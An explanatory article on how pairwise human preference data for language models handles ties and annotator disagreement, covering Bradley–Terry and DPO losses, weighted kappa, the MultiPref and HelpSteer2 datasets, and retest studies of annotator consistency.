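# How people differ in their preferences between language model responses, and how pairwise preference data treats ties

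## Pairwise preferences and the scores computed from them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large amounts of text. Developers then tune them to give answers that people like, relying heavily on pairwise judgments, in which a person reads a question and two answers and says which answer is better. Public rankings of language models also use these judgments. People often disagree about which answer is better, and they often find the two about equal. The standard methods reduce all the judgments of two answers to a single number, so a pair that everyone finds equal can get the same number as a pair that divides people evenly. Whether this happens depends on which judgments people are allowed to give and how developers count them.

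### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of one prompt (the text that a user sends to the model), two responses, and one or more human judgments of them. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, whether they are paid workers, study participants or volunteers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, draws two responses from it for the same prompt and shows both to an annotator, who picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The responses can also come from two different models, as in Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers.

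A pairwise label records only which response the annotator liked better, even if both are correct or both are wrong.

Some annotation formats use a graded scale, which records how much better the preferred response is as well as which one is preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other has eight points and no middle, so the annotator can express a very weak preference (a near-tie) but must still choose a response. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic used the eight-point scale but discarded the grades and trained only on which response was preferred. He also reproduces two ChatGPT responses that the site asked him to choose between. Their content is nearly the same, which suggests how noisy a single choice can be.

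### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r. The reward margin d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is

p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The probability is 0.5 when d = 0, 0.88 when d = 2, and 0.12 when d = −2. Because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a score by itself has no meaning. The formula also leaves no probability for a tie, since the probabilities of A and B add up to one.

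A reward model is a model that produces such scores. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. They train it on preference pairs by minimizing the loss

loss = −log σ(d)

where d is now the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by two points, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 2.13 if it has them the wrong way round by two points.

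For a single label, a bigger margin always means a smaller loss, so there is no best value of d. Once annotators contradict each other there is one. If a share q of them prefers A, the total loss is lowest at d = log(q / (1 − q)), which is the margin at which the formula gives back exactly the share q. When 70 of 100 prefer A, that margin is 0.85. (A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs with the same parameters and will rarely hit such a value exactly, but this is where the loss pulls it.)

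The formula makes the strong assumption that each response has one score, shared by all annotators. Rafailov and colleagues describe a single hidden reward that generates every label in the dataset. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, define the score as the reward function "of the annotator", in the singular. Under this assumption, differences between people have to be chance. Suppose again that 70 of 100 annotators prefer A. Each of the 100 might choose A seven times out of ten, or 70 might always choose A and the other 30 always choose B. With one vote per person, both cases produce the same expected count and the same fitted margin of 0.85. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, arguing that most of the disagreement they examined reflects individual preferences rather than random error.

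### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of using a reward model, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this can push the language model toward unusual responses that the reward model doesn't score reliably. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

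Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They showed that the language model that best balances reward against this penalty already contains the reward, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. The reward margin can therefore come straight from probabilities:

d = β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

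Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to response A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference model. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the margin is 0.14 and the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred is 0.53. DPO uses the loss given above, −log σ(d), so it also assumes a shared score and has no outcome for ties.

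Ranking models uses the same formula, with a rating for each model instead of a score for each response. Voters may declare ties, so the ratings have to account for them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, taken from chess, which scores a loss as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1. Chatbot Arena's version applied a win and a loss at once. Both methods move the two ratings closer together. The half-win convention is to count a tie as half a win for each side, or to give it the training label 0.5.

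### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how far two annotators agree is the percentage of items on which they gave the same answer. It flatters them, since two people answering at random will also coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is how often the annotators would agree if each gave "A", "tie" and "B" as often as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use the example of two obstetricians who sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. The obstetricians agree on 17 recordings, or 85%, while the agreement expected by chance is 52%, so kappa is 0.69. They suggest that kappa is easiest to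 interpret in terms of disagreement: the two obstetricians disagree 0.31 times as often as they would by chance.

With preference pairs the answers have an order, and that calls for a refinement. Here are invented figures for two annotators who judge the same 100 pairs:

| First annotator (rows), second annotator (columns) | A better | Tie | B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
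| Tie | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| B better | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36, so kappa is 0.34 / 0.64 = 0.53. Unweighted kappa treats "A better" against "tie" the same as "A better" against "B better". Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so a preference against a tie gets a weight of 1 and opposite preferences get a weight of 4. The weighted disagreement in the table is (20 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.6, and the disagreement expected by chance is 1.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/1.6, or about 0.63.

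Suppose the same two people say "tie" on the same 20 pairs, and in all 30 of their disagreements they prefer opposite responses, 15 in each direction. The totals and plain kappa (0.53) stay the same, but weighted kappa drops to 0.25. Weighted kappa is the better measure for distinguishing opposite preferences from differences over what counts as a tie. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two widely used preference datasets, so weighted disagreement in those datasets is about 73% and 61% of the level expected by chance.

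According to Vanbelle and colleagues, the most common approach for more than two annotators is to average kappa over all pairs of annotators. Either kappa is a single figure for a whole dataset, so it does not identify the disputed preference pairs, those on which annotators prefer different responses.

Most training pipelines discard disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the standard treatment, in which several annotators judge a pair and the developer keeps the answer that most of them chose. A three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a five-to-zero vote. If the training data includes all five votes, the loss for a three-to-two pair is lowest at a margin of 0.41. If it includes only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it would for a unanimous pair.

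### What a tie can mean

Annotators declare ties for different reasons, but the recorded vote is the same. They may have found the responses equally good or equally bad. Some interfaces offer a separate button for "both are bad", but analysts often merge the two; *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, counts cases where both responses are poor as ties. Annotators may also have been unable to tell which response was better. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces this interpretation to the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who argued in 1967 that a judge will report no preference when the difference falls below a threshold of perception. On the graded scales that Afsharrad and colleagues model, the middle point covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure which is better". An annotator in a hurry can also click "tie"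 without having read either response carefully.

The chance of a tie also depends on the prompt. Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty rating and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because any decent model gets an easy factual question right. The gap between the two models' own ratings made almost no difference. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares tie rates across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena and finds that they tend to be lower when the gap in preference is larger (a correlation of −0.575). Both results can be right, because a tie rate for two models averages over hundreds of votes, and an influence too weak to predict any one vote can still show up in the averages.

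Ties are too common to ignore, though estimates of their rate vary a lot. They make up 30–40% of the votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues used. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a median tie rate of 11.4% between models with many votes. The rate also depends on who is judging. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 was used as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide which response is better) and called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn conversations.

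### Two pairs with the same score

Suppose 100 annotators vote on each of two preference pairs. On pair P, all 100 say "tie", which is easy to distinguish from the votes on pair Q, where 50 prefer response A and 50 prefer response B.

Now apply the half-win convention. A tie gets the label 0.5, so half of its weight goes to the loss for "A preferred" and half to the loss for "B preferred":

loss for one tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

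This is a special case of the soft-label loss that Afsharrad and colleagues discuss, in which a label can be any probability and not just 0 or 1. For pair P, the 100 ties add up to

−50 log σ(d) − 50 log σ(−d)

For pair Q, the 50 votes for A contribute −log σ(d) each and the 50 votes for B contribute −log σ(−d) each. The total is

−50 log σ(d) − 50 log σ(−d)

The two expressions are equal for every d. Their slope, 100 × (σ(d) − ½), is zero only at d = 0, where the total loss reaches its minimum of 69.3. The loss is 81.3 at d = 1 and 112.7 at d = 2. Training a reward model longer or making it larger does not help, because nothing in the loss distinguishes P from Q.

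DPO gives the same result. Chen and colleagues calculate that when the true probability of preferring A is one half, the ideal margin is zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities for the two responses. This is harmless for pair P, where nobody minds which response they get, but for pair Q either response disappoints half the people.

The votes themselves still differ, with average agreement between two annotators at 100% on P and 49.5% on Q. A model that gives ties their own probability can use this difference if the dataset recorded the ties as ties. Many datasets lose the difference before anyone fits a model. If the developer drops ties, P disappears from the data. Under a forced choice, if the 100 annotators of P pick at random, they will split about 50 to 50, and P will look like Q. If they instead fall back on a habit, such as taking the longer response,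 P will look like a real preference. And where only one annotator judges each pair, Q is recorded as a plain win for A or for B, with no sign that anyone would have disagreed.

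## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: how often annotators disagree and about what

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are preference datasets whose creators collected several judgments of each pair of responses but at first published only a combined label. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations with the creators' help and used them to study how often annotators disagree and why.

### The two designs

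MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. Annotators mark one response as slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. The 189 annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and judged about 225 pairs each. All were fluent in English, and the organisers screened them by education.

The version of HelpSteer2 that Zhang and colleagues analysed has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each. The annotators read both responses and score each one from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, but don't say which they prefer. Zhang and colleagues infer the preference from the difference between the two scores, counting equal scores as a tie, a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. The annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through Scale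 AI, a data-labelling company. The prompts in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come mainly from real conversations with chatbots.

Averaging such scores can hide disagreement among annotators, as the half-win convention does. Suppose three annotators give response A the scores 5, 3 and 1, and response B 1, 3 and 5. Both responses average 3, as they would if every annotator had given both a 3.

### Which pairs count as disputed

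Zhang and colleagues call a pair disputed (their term is "diverging preferences") if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. They leave out pairs on which everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. They also report a stricter count, of pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Some invented votes for a pair in MultiPref show how the two counts work:

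| Votes of the four annotators | Disputed? | Strong preferences on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Four ties | No | No |
| Two "A slightly better", two "B slightly better" | No | No |
| One "A significantly better", two "A slightly better", one "B slightly better" | Yes | No |
| Two "A significantly better", one "B significantly better", one tie | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues put a pair in their high-agreement group when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, so a pair with three votes for response A and one tie would not count as a dispute.

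The rule is a sensible way to tell "equal" from "divided". Annotators who see almost no difference between two responses may well lean in opposite directions, and it would be odd to call that a disagreement. But the rule also excludes disagreements that are real but mild.

By this rule, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The stricter count, which includes only pairs with strong preferences on both sides, is 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. These pairs make up a little over a quarter of the disputed pairs in MultiPref, but more than three-fifths in HelpSteer2.

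These percentages depend on how many people judge each pair. Suppose 85% of all people would prefer response A and 15% would prefer B. A group of three annotators will include at least one person from each side 38% of the time, a group of four 48%, and a group of five 56%. With enough annotators, nearly every pair would have someone on each side. The 39% therefore applies to groups of four and does not measure the share of questions that divide the public.

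### What the kappas mean

Weighted kappa avoids this problem because it compares annotators two at a time. The values, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, are low, and a simplified case shows how low. Suppose that every pair has one better response, that A and B are equally often the better one, and that nobody declares a tie. If each annotator picks the worse response with probability e, independently of the others, then

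κ = (1 − 2e)²

MultiPref's annotators, with a kappa of 0.268, agree about as well as people who each pick the wrong response 24% of the time (e = 24%). A kappa of 0.389 corresponds to an e of 19%.

Annotators who chose the other response aren't necessarily wrong, though. Kappa would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 24% of people, a different 24% for each pair, really preferred that response. The same is true of a Bradley–Terry margin.

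### How much the format matters

The two formats could easily produce different rates of dispute. HelpSteer2's five-point scale is coarse, so an annotator who likes B a little more than A may still give both a 4. HelpSteer2 then records a tie where MultiPref would probably have recorded a slight preference, which would lower the number of disputed pairs in HelpSteer2. The format may also explain why strong disputes are more common in HelpSteer2, since annotators may be more willing to give two responses scores of 2 and 4 than to call one "significantly" better.

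Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this more directly in a small experiment, reported in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had the same people judge the same pairs in both formats. They took 720 pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each pair. In one round, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together and either chose one as a little or much better, or chose neither. The rounds took place at different times, with the items in a new order.

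Their agreement figures give the following comparison of two annotators judging the same pair. (The shares in the second and third rows follow by subtraction from the two agreement rates that Dsouza and Kovatchev report.)

| | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| One tie, one preference | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

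Direct choice produced opposite preferences in 19% of pairs, compared with 14% for separate scores. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 differ in the same direction, so the format probably explains part of the gap between 39% and 24%. But kappa was nearly the same in both formats, because separate scores gave fewer opposite preferences but more pairs where one annotator had a tie and another had a preference. These results come from only 33 students, but they suggest that the format doesn't explain why kappa is so much lower in MultiPref.

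Other differences between MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could also explain their different levels of disagreement. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where annotators have to decide whether a refusal is better than an answer. The two datasets also had different annotator pools and instructions.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether annotators disagreed on the same items in the two formats. They called an item ambiguous when its two annotators were at least three points apart, either on the 1-to-5 scores or on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in both formats, and that disagreement depends more on the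 design of the task than on the item. With only two annotators per item, some of this instability must be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat "disputed" as a fixed property of a preference pair. Some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues count as disputed in HelpSteer2 might not have been disputed in MultiPref's format, and vice versa.

### The pairs that HelpSteer2 first left out

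The original release of HelpSteer2 would have shown less disagreement. According to Zhang and colleagues, its creators had removed the samples with high disagreement, leaving about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues put them back to study disagreement. Their version has about 12,000 pairs, so the filter probably removed about one pair in six. That is close to the 15% of pairs with strong preferences on both sides, although the two groups may not be the same.

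A developer who wants one label per pair has reason to use such a filter, because a pair on which annotators contradict each other is of little use, and some of the contradictions will be mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried the same thing on their own data. Dropping the ambiguous items raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for separate scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for direct choice. They lost only 10–12% of the items and considered the remaining data to be of high quality.

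However, part of the improvement comes from how kappa is calculated. Quadratic weights make kappa most sensitive to the largest disagreements, and the filter removes exactly those, so kappa would rise even if every removed judgment were careful and sincere. Unlike dropping ties, which removes the pairs that everyone finds equal, this filter removes the pairs that divide people most, so a reward model is never trained on them. Users can't tell from the published file which kinds of question those pairs concerned.

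### What annotators disagree about

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped in four classes. A pair can have more than one cause. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
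| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four categories | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

A prompt is underspecified when it allows more than one sensible reading. One user in HelpSteer2 asked the model to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database server. The first response described itself as a robust and scalable server. The second agreed to pretend and printed the text a real server shows while waiting for a command. The user may have wanted either response, and the annotators could not ask which.

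Style is the largest class of disagreement, and verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. A user in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Earlier research had found that annotators tend to favour longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about the right length, so many people prefer shorter responses despite the average.

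The other causes in this class are similar. Of two responses comparing the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu, one used a numbered list and the other used headings. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat assumed different levels of physics knowledge. Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" differed in ways that are a matter of literary taste.

Annotators also disagree about refusals. In one MultiPref pair, the user wanted ideas for a video game they were designing about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, and the other called it a fascinating question and engaged with it. Annotators can also disagree when both responses refuse, for example when one corrects the user's assumption and the other only apologises. Refusals are much more common in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, which fits the difference in their prompts. The most common of the four refusal categories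 covers 20% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref, while none covers more than 4% in HelpSteer2.

The last class of disagreement is about errors in the responses. In HelpSteer2, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who knows the subject will mark this down, but one who doesn't may find the response clear and confident. Annotators who notice a mistake also sometimes disagree about how much it matters.

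Each column covers 100 pairs, so a difference as large as the one between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance. The shares in each column add up to about 160% when the four refusal categories are counted separately, so a disputed pair has about 1.6 causes on average.

### Taste or error

This reading is the basis for Zhang and colleagues' claim that most disagreement comes from individual preference. They report that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by matters such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. The claim matters for training because the usual remedies for noise (majority votes, filters, more annotators) make sense only if there is a right answer.

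Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompt and the two responses, without asking the annotators, so the evidence is weaker than the claim. Their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is usually considered moderate agreement, even though two readers had to choose exactly the same set of causes for a pair of responses to count as agreeing. When they also gave partial credit for overlapping sets, using a related statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. But readers can agree that two responses differ in length without knowing whether length decided anyone's vote.

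Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, including pairs on which all annotators agree. Showing that verbosity causes disputes would require knowing how often readers would also pick it out in undisputed pairs, but Zhang and colleagues applied their list only to disputed ones. If 38% of the undisputed pairs in MultiPref also had a striking difference in length, the figure for disputed pairs would not be evidence that verbosity causes disputes.

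The list also has no entry for carelessness. Its "errors" are errors in the responses, and the text doesn't show whether an annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a paper on safety labelling, attributes disagreement to annotators misunderstanding the task or making mistakes, instructions that are open to interpretation, and real differences in values. The first requires quality control, the second clearer instructions, and the third a decision about whose view should count. Zhang and colleagues' method can't detect the first, and asking the annotators would not fully solve that problem, because the same paper points out that the reasons people report often don't match how they actually decided.

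The strict count is better evidence of real division. If two responses were close in quality, annotators should mostly declare ties or slight preferences. When one annotator finds A significantly better and another finds B significantly better, they are probably judging by different standards. Rare slips could produce as many of these pairs as MultiPref has, but they can't explain how low its overall agreement is. Suppose every pair had a clear winner, all annotators marked strong preferences, and each marked the wrong response by mistake 3% of the time. A group of four would then show strong preferences in both directions on 11% of pairs, as in MultiPref, but kappa under the simple model above would be 0.88, and in MultiPref it is 0.268. Agreement that low requires frequent error, real differences between people, many pairs that are hard to judge, or some mixture of these.

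Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment suggests that annotators may often make errors. They compared each annotator's direct choice between two responses with the preference implied by the same annotator's separate scores. The two matched on only 60% of pairs and were opposite on 12%. Two annotators using the same format had opposite preferences not much more often, on 14% or 19% of pairs depending on the format. If most disagreement came from stable personal taste, annotators should contradict themselves far less often than they contradict each other.

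The comparison is not quite a fair test of the taste explanation, because the format changed between the two rounds. Scoring a response alone may draw attention to its faults, while seeing two together draws attention to how they differ, so a person with stable tastes could give different answers in the two rounds. The annotators were also students working from deliberately vague instructions.

MultiPref has about 225 judgments per person, enough to check whether the annotators who chose the short answer about the necklace also chose short answers elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues don't report this check. If those choices reflected a lasting taste for brevity rather than careless clicks, the pattern would show up across many pairs. Neither dataset includes repeated judgments of the same pair by the same person in the same format, so neither can show how much of the disagreement would remain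 if each annotator were consistent.

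## Repeated judgments: separating taste from inconsistency

Researchers can separate differences in taste from inconsistency by showing the same person the same pair twice, or by collecting many judgments from each person and looking for habits.

### What single votes leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of data can establish. They consider a forced choice in which annotators with no preference pick at random. Suppose the votes on a pair split evenly. Three very different populations would produce that split:

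| Population | Two people disagree | One person contradicts their own earlier vote | Would declare a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds A and B equal | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Single forced choices cannot distinguish the three populations, however many are collected. Repeated votes identify the second population and a tie option identifies the third, so a dataset needs both.

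Repeated votes also give an amount:

lasting disagreement = D_different − D_same

D_different is how often two people disagree, and D_same is how often one person disagrees with themselves. If a person picks A with probability a, their own two votes differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Two people who have the same a disagree equally often, so D_different − D_same is zero. If a varies from person to person, D_different exceeds D_same by twice the variance of a.

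Saravanan and colleagues prove this and check it only on simulated data. The result assumes that a person's two votes are independent. Someone who remembers the first vote and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, which makes differences in taste look larger.

### What 68% consistency would produce

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which people who judged a pair twice picked the same response 68% of the time. If people with identical tastes were this consistent, two of them would also agree with each other 68% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, despite having no difference in taste. If all pairs were also equally hard, each person would pick the response the group favours 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

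Four such annotators would disagree among themselves on 59% of pairs. The simplified model applied above to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 gives a kappa of 0.36 for them, between the values for those two datasets (0.268 and 0.389). Inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement in both datasets, if their annotators are as inconsistent as the people in the retest.

Agreement rates from early work on preference training are in the same range. *DMoERM* (2024) puts them at 60–75% and treats the disagreement as noise in the training data. Its sources include a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which annotators compared summaries. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for the dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Its 50 participants matched that dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. People who had identical tastes and were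 68% consistent would agree with each other more often than that.

More votes can correct for annotators' inconsistency, but they can't resolve differences in taste. If each annotator picks the shared favourite 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If 20% of people really prefer the other response, extra votes only give a more precise estimate of that share.

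Inconsistency also makes real differences in taste harder to detect. Suppose one person in five prefers B, the rest prefer A, and everyone picks their own favourite 80% of the time. Two people then disagree 44% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time, a gap of 12 points. If everyone always picked their favourite, the gap would be 32 points. Detecting a minority taste among inconsistent annotators therefore takes a large retest.

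### Ten people, three days apart

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was part of a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered facts about them. Participants from Prolific supplied facts about their lives and queries from their own ChatGPT history. A language model answered each query twice, once with nine of those facts and once without, and the participant compared the two answers on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory suggested noon, when the participant usually works best, but the participant rated the answer without memory much better.

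Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. The intervals in this table are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts:

| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

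We would expect people to repeat weak preferences less often, because these are closer to ties. But a gap of 15 points would turn up about one time in six even if people repeated both kinds of preference equally often. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because they treat the 75 judgments as independent. Each person contributed seven or eight, so a single careless participant could shift the rates noticeably.

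When retested, people did not repeat 24 of their 75 preferences. The published figures don't show how many of those 24 were reversals and how many were changes to "about the same". If most were changes to a tie, the participants rarely reversed themselves, and the 32% in the example above is too high for a forced choice between A and B. Because all the first judgments were preferences, the retest also can't show whether someone who declares a tie will declare it again.

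The researchers also had a language model select the pairs with the most substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs. On the other hand, some answers may have changed for good reasons, such as a presentation deadline passing in the three days between judgments.

The researchers fitted and tested their reward model only on 291 "much better" pairs, out of 821 usable judgments, because "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent. The model predicted 72.8% of the choices correctly, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. However, a model could exceed the retest rate. With only two possible answers, a person who repeats 73.9% of their choices picks their favourite about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the favourite would be right equally often.

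### Other evidence on consistency

Two other small retests found that annotators repeated their own answers about 67% to 82% of the time, but neither asked which response they preferred. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who scored answers for completeness gave the same answer 82% of the time on five repeated questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Scoring completeness may well be easier to do consistently than choosing a preferred response.

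In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistency in existing datasets by comparing how the same annotator rated similar prompts. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would largely cancel out in an average, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is systematic. But because the prompts were similar rather than repeated, an annotator may have had a reason to rate two of them differently, and removing such annotators could also remove a point of view.

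Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question. They expect annotators to lack settled opinions mainly when judging values or unfamiliar matters.

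They also point out that retests cannot detect when annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their choices, so the subtraction above will count their disagreement as lasting, even though they are answering different questions. Modeling each person's taste separately would preserve the misunderstanding.

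Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor substitute for asking them to choose again. *Aligning to Illusions* reports 200 trials in which researchers secretly swapped a participant's choice for the other response and asked for a justification. They sorted the justifications into those that fitted the swapped response, those that fitted the original choice and those too vague to tell. Some people who did not report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a person can have a real preference and still fail to notice when someone misreports it.

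### Habits across many judgments

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retests cost time and money. One person's judgments on many different pairs can answer part of the same question without a retest. Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response 60% of the time. Over ten pairs, we can't distinguish that from chance, but it is three standard deviations from an even split over 225 pairs, the typical number per annotator in MultiPref. This method works only for habits that recur across pairs and that someone thinks to measure. Unless the order is random, it also picks up habits unrelated to taste, such as favouring the response on the left.

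Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that annotators had stable habits in two tasks that don't involve preferences between responses. In one, they decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they score how closely two sentences match in meaning. Each dataset has four annotators, who explain every answer in writing.

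On the first task, a classifier that saw one answer and its explanation identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached that accuracy only after the researchers removed most of the content of the sentences under discussion from the text's representation. When they averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging cancels out the content of individual items and leaves what the annotator does repeatedly.

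Language models can also learn these habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues trained small models to imitate each annotator, first on that person's annotations and then with a version of DPO. The chosen response was the target annotator's own answer and explanation, and the rejected one was another annotator's for the same item. The DPO stage improved the imitation, but describing the annotator in a prompt worked poorly.

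Much of this signal is writing style, though. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" and words such as "might" most often. The annotators also differed in how often they chose each label, which is more relevant to preference data. But an annotator with a recognisable writing style can still change their mind about which response is better.

Stable averages are even weaker evidence that individuals judge consistently, because an average can be very stable whether or not they do. For example, *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, then repeatedly divided the judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the responses labelled the advertising and 0.966 when they did not.

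Knowing which votes came from the same person matters even to a developer who wants one model for everybody. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who score summaries by length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

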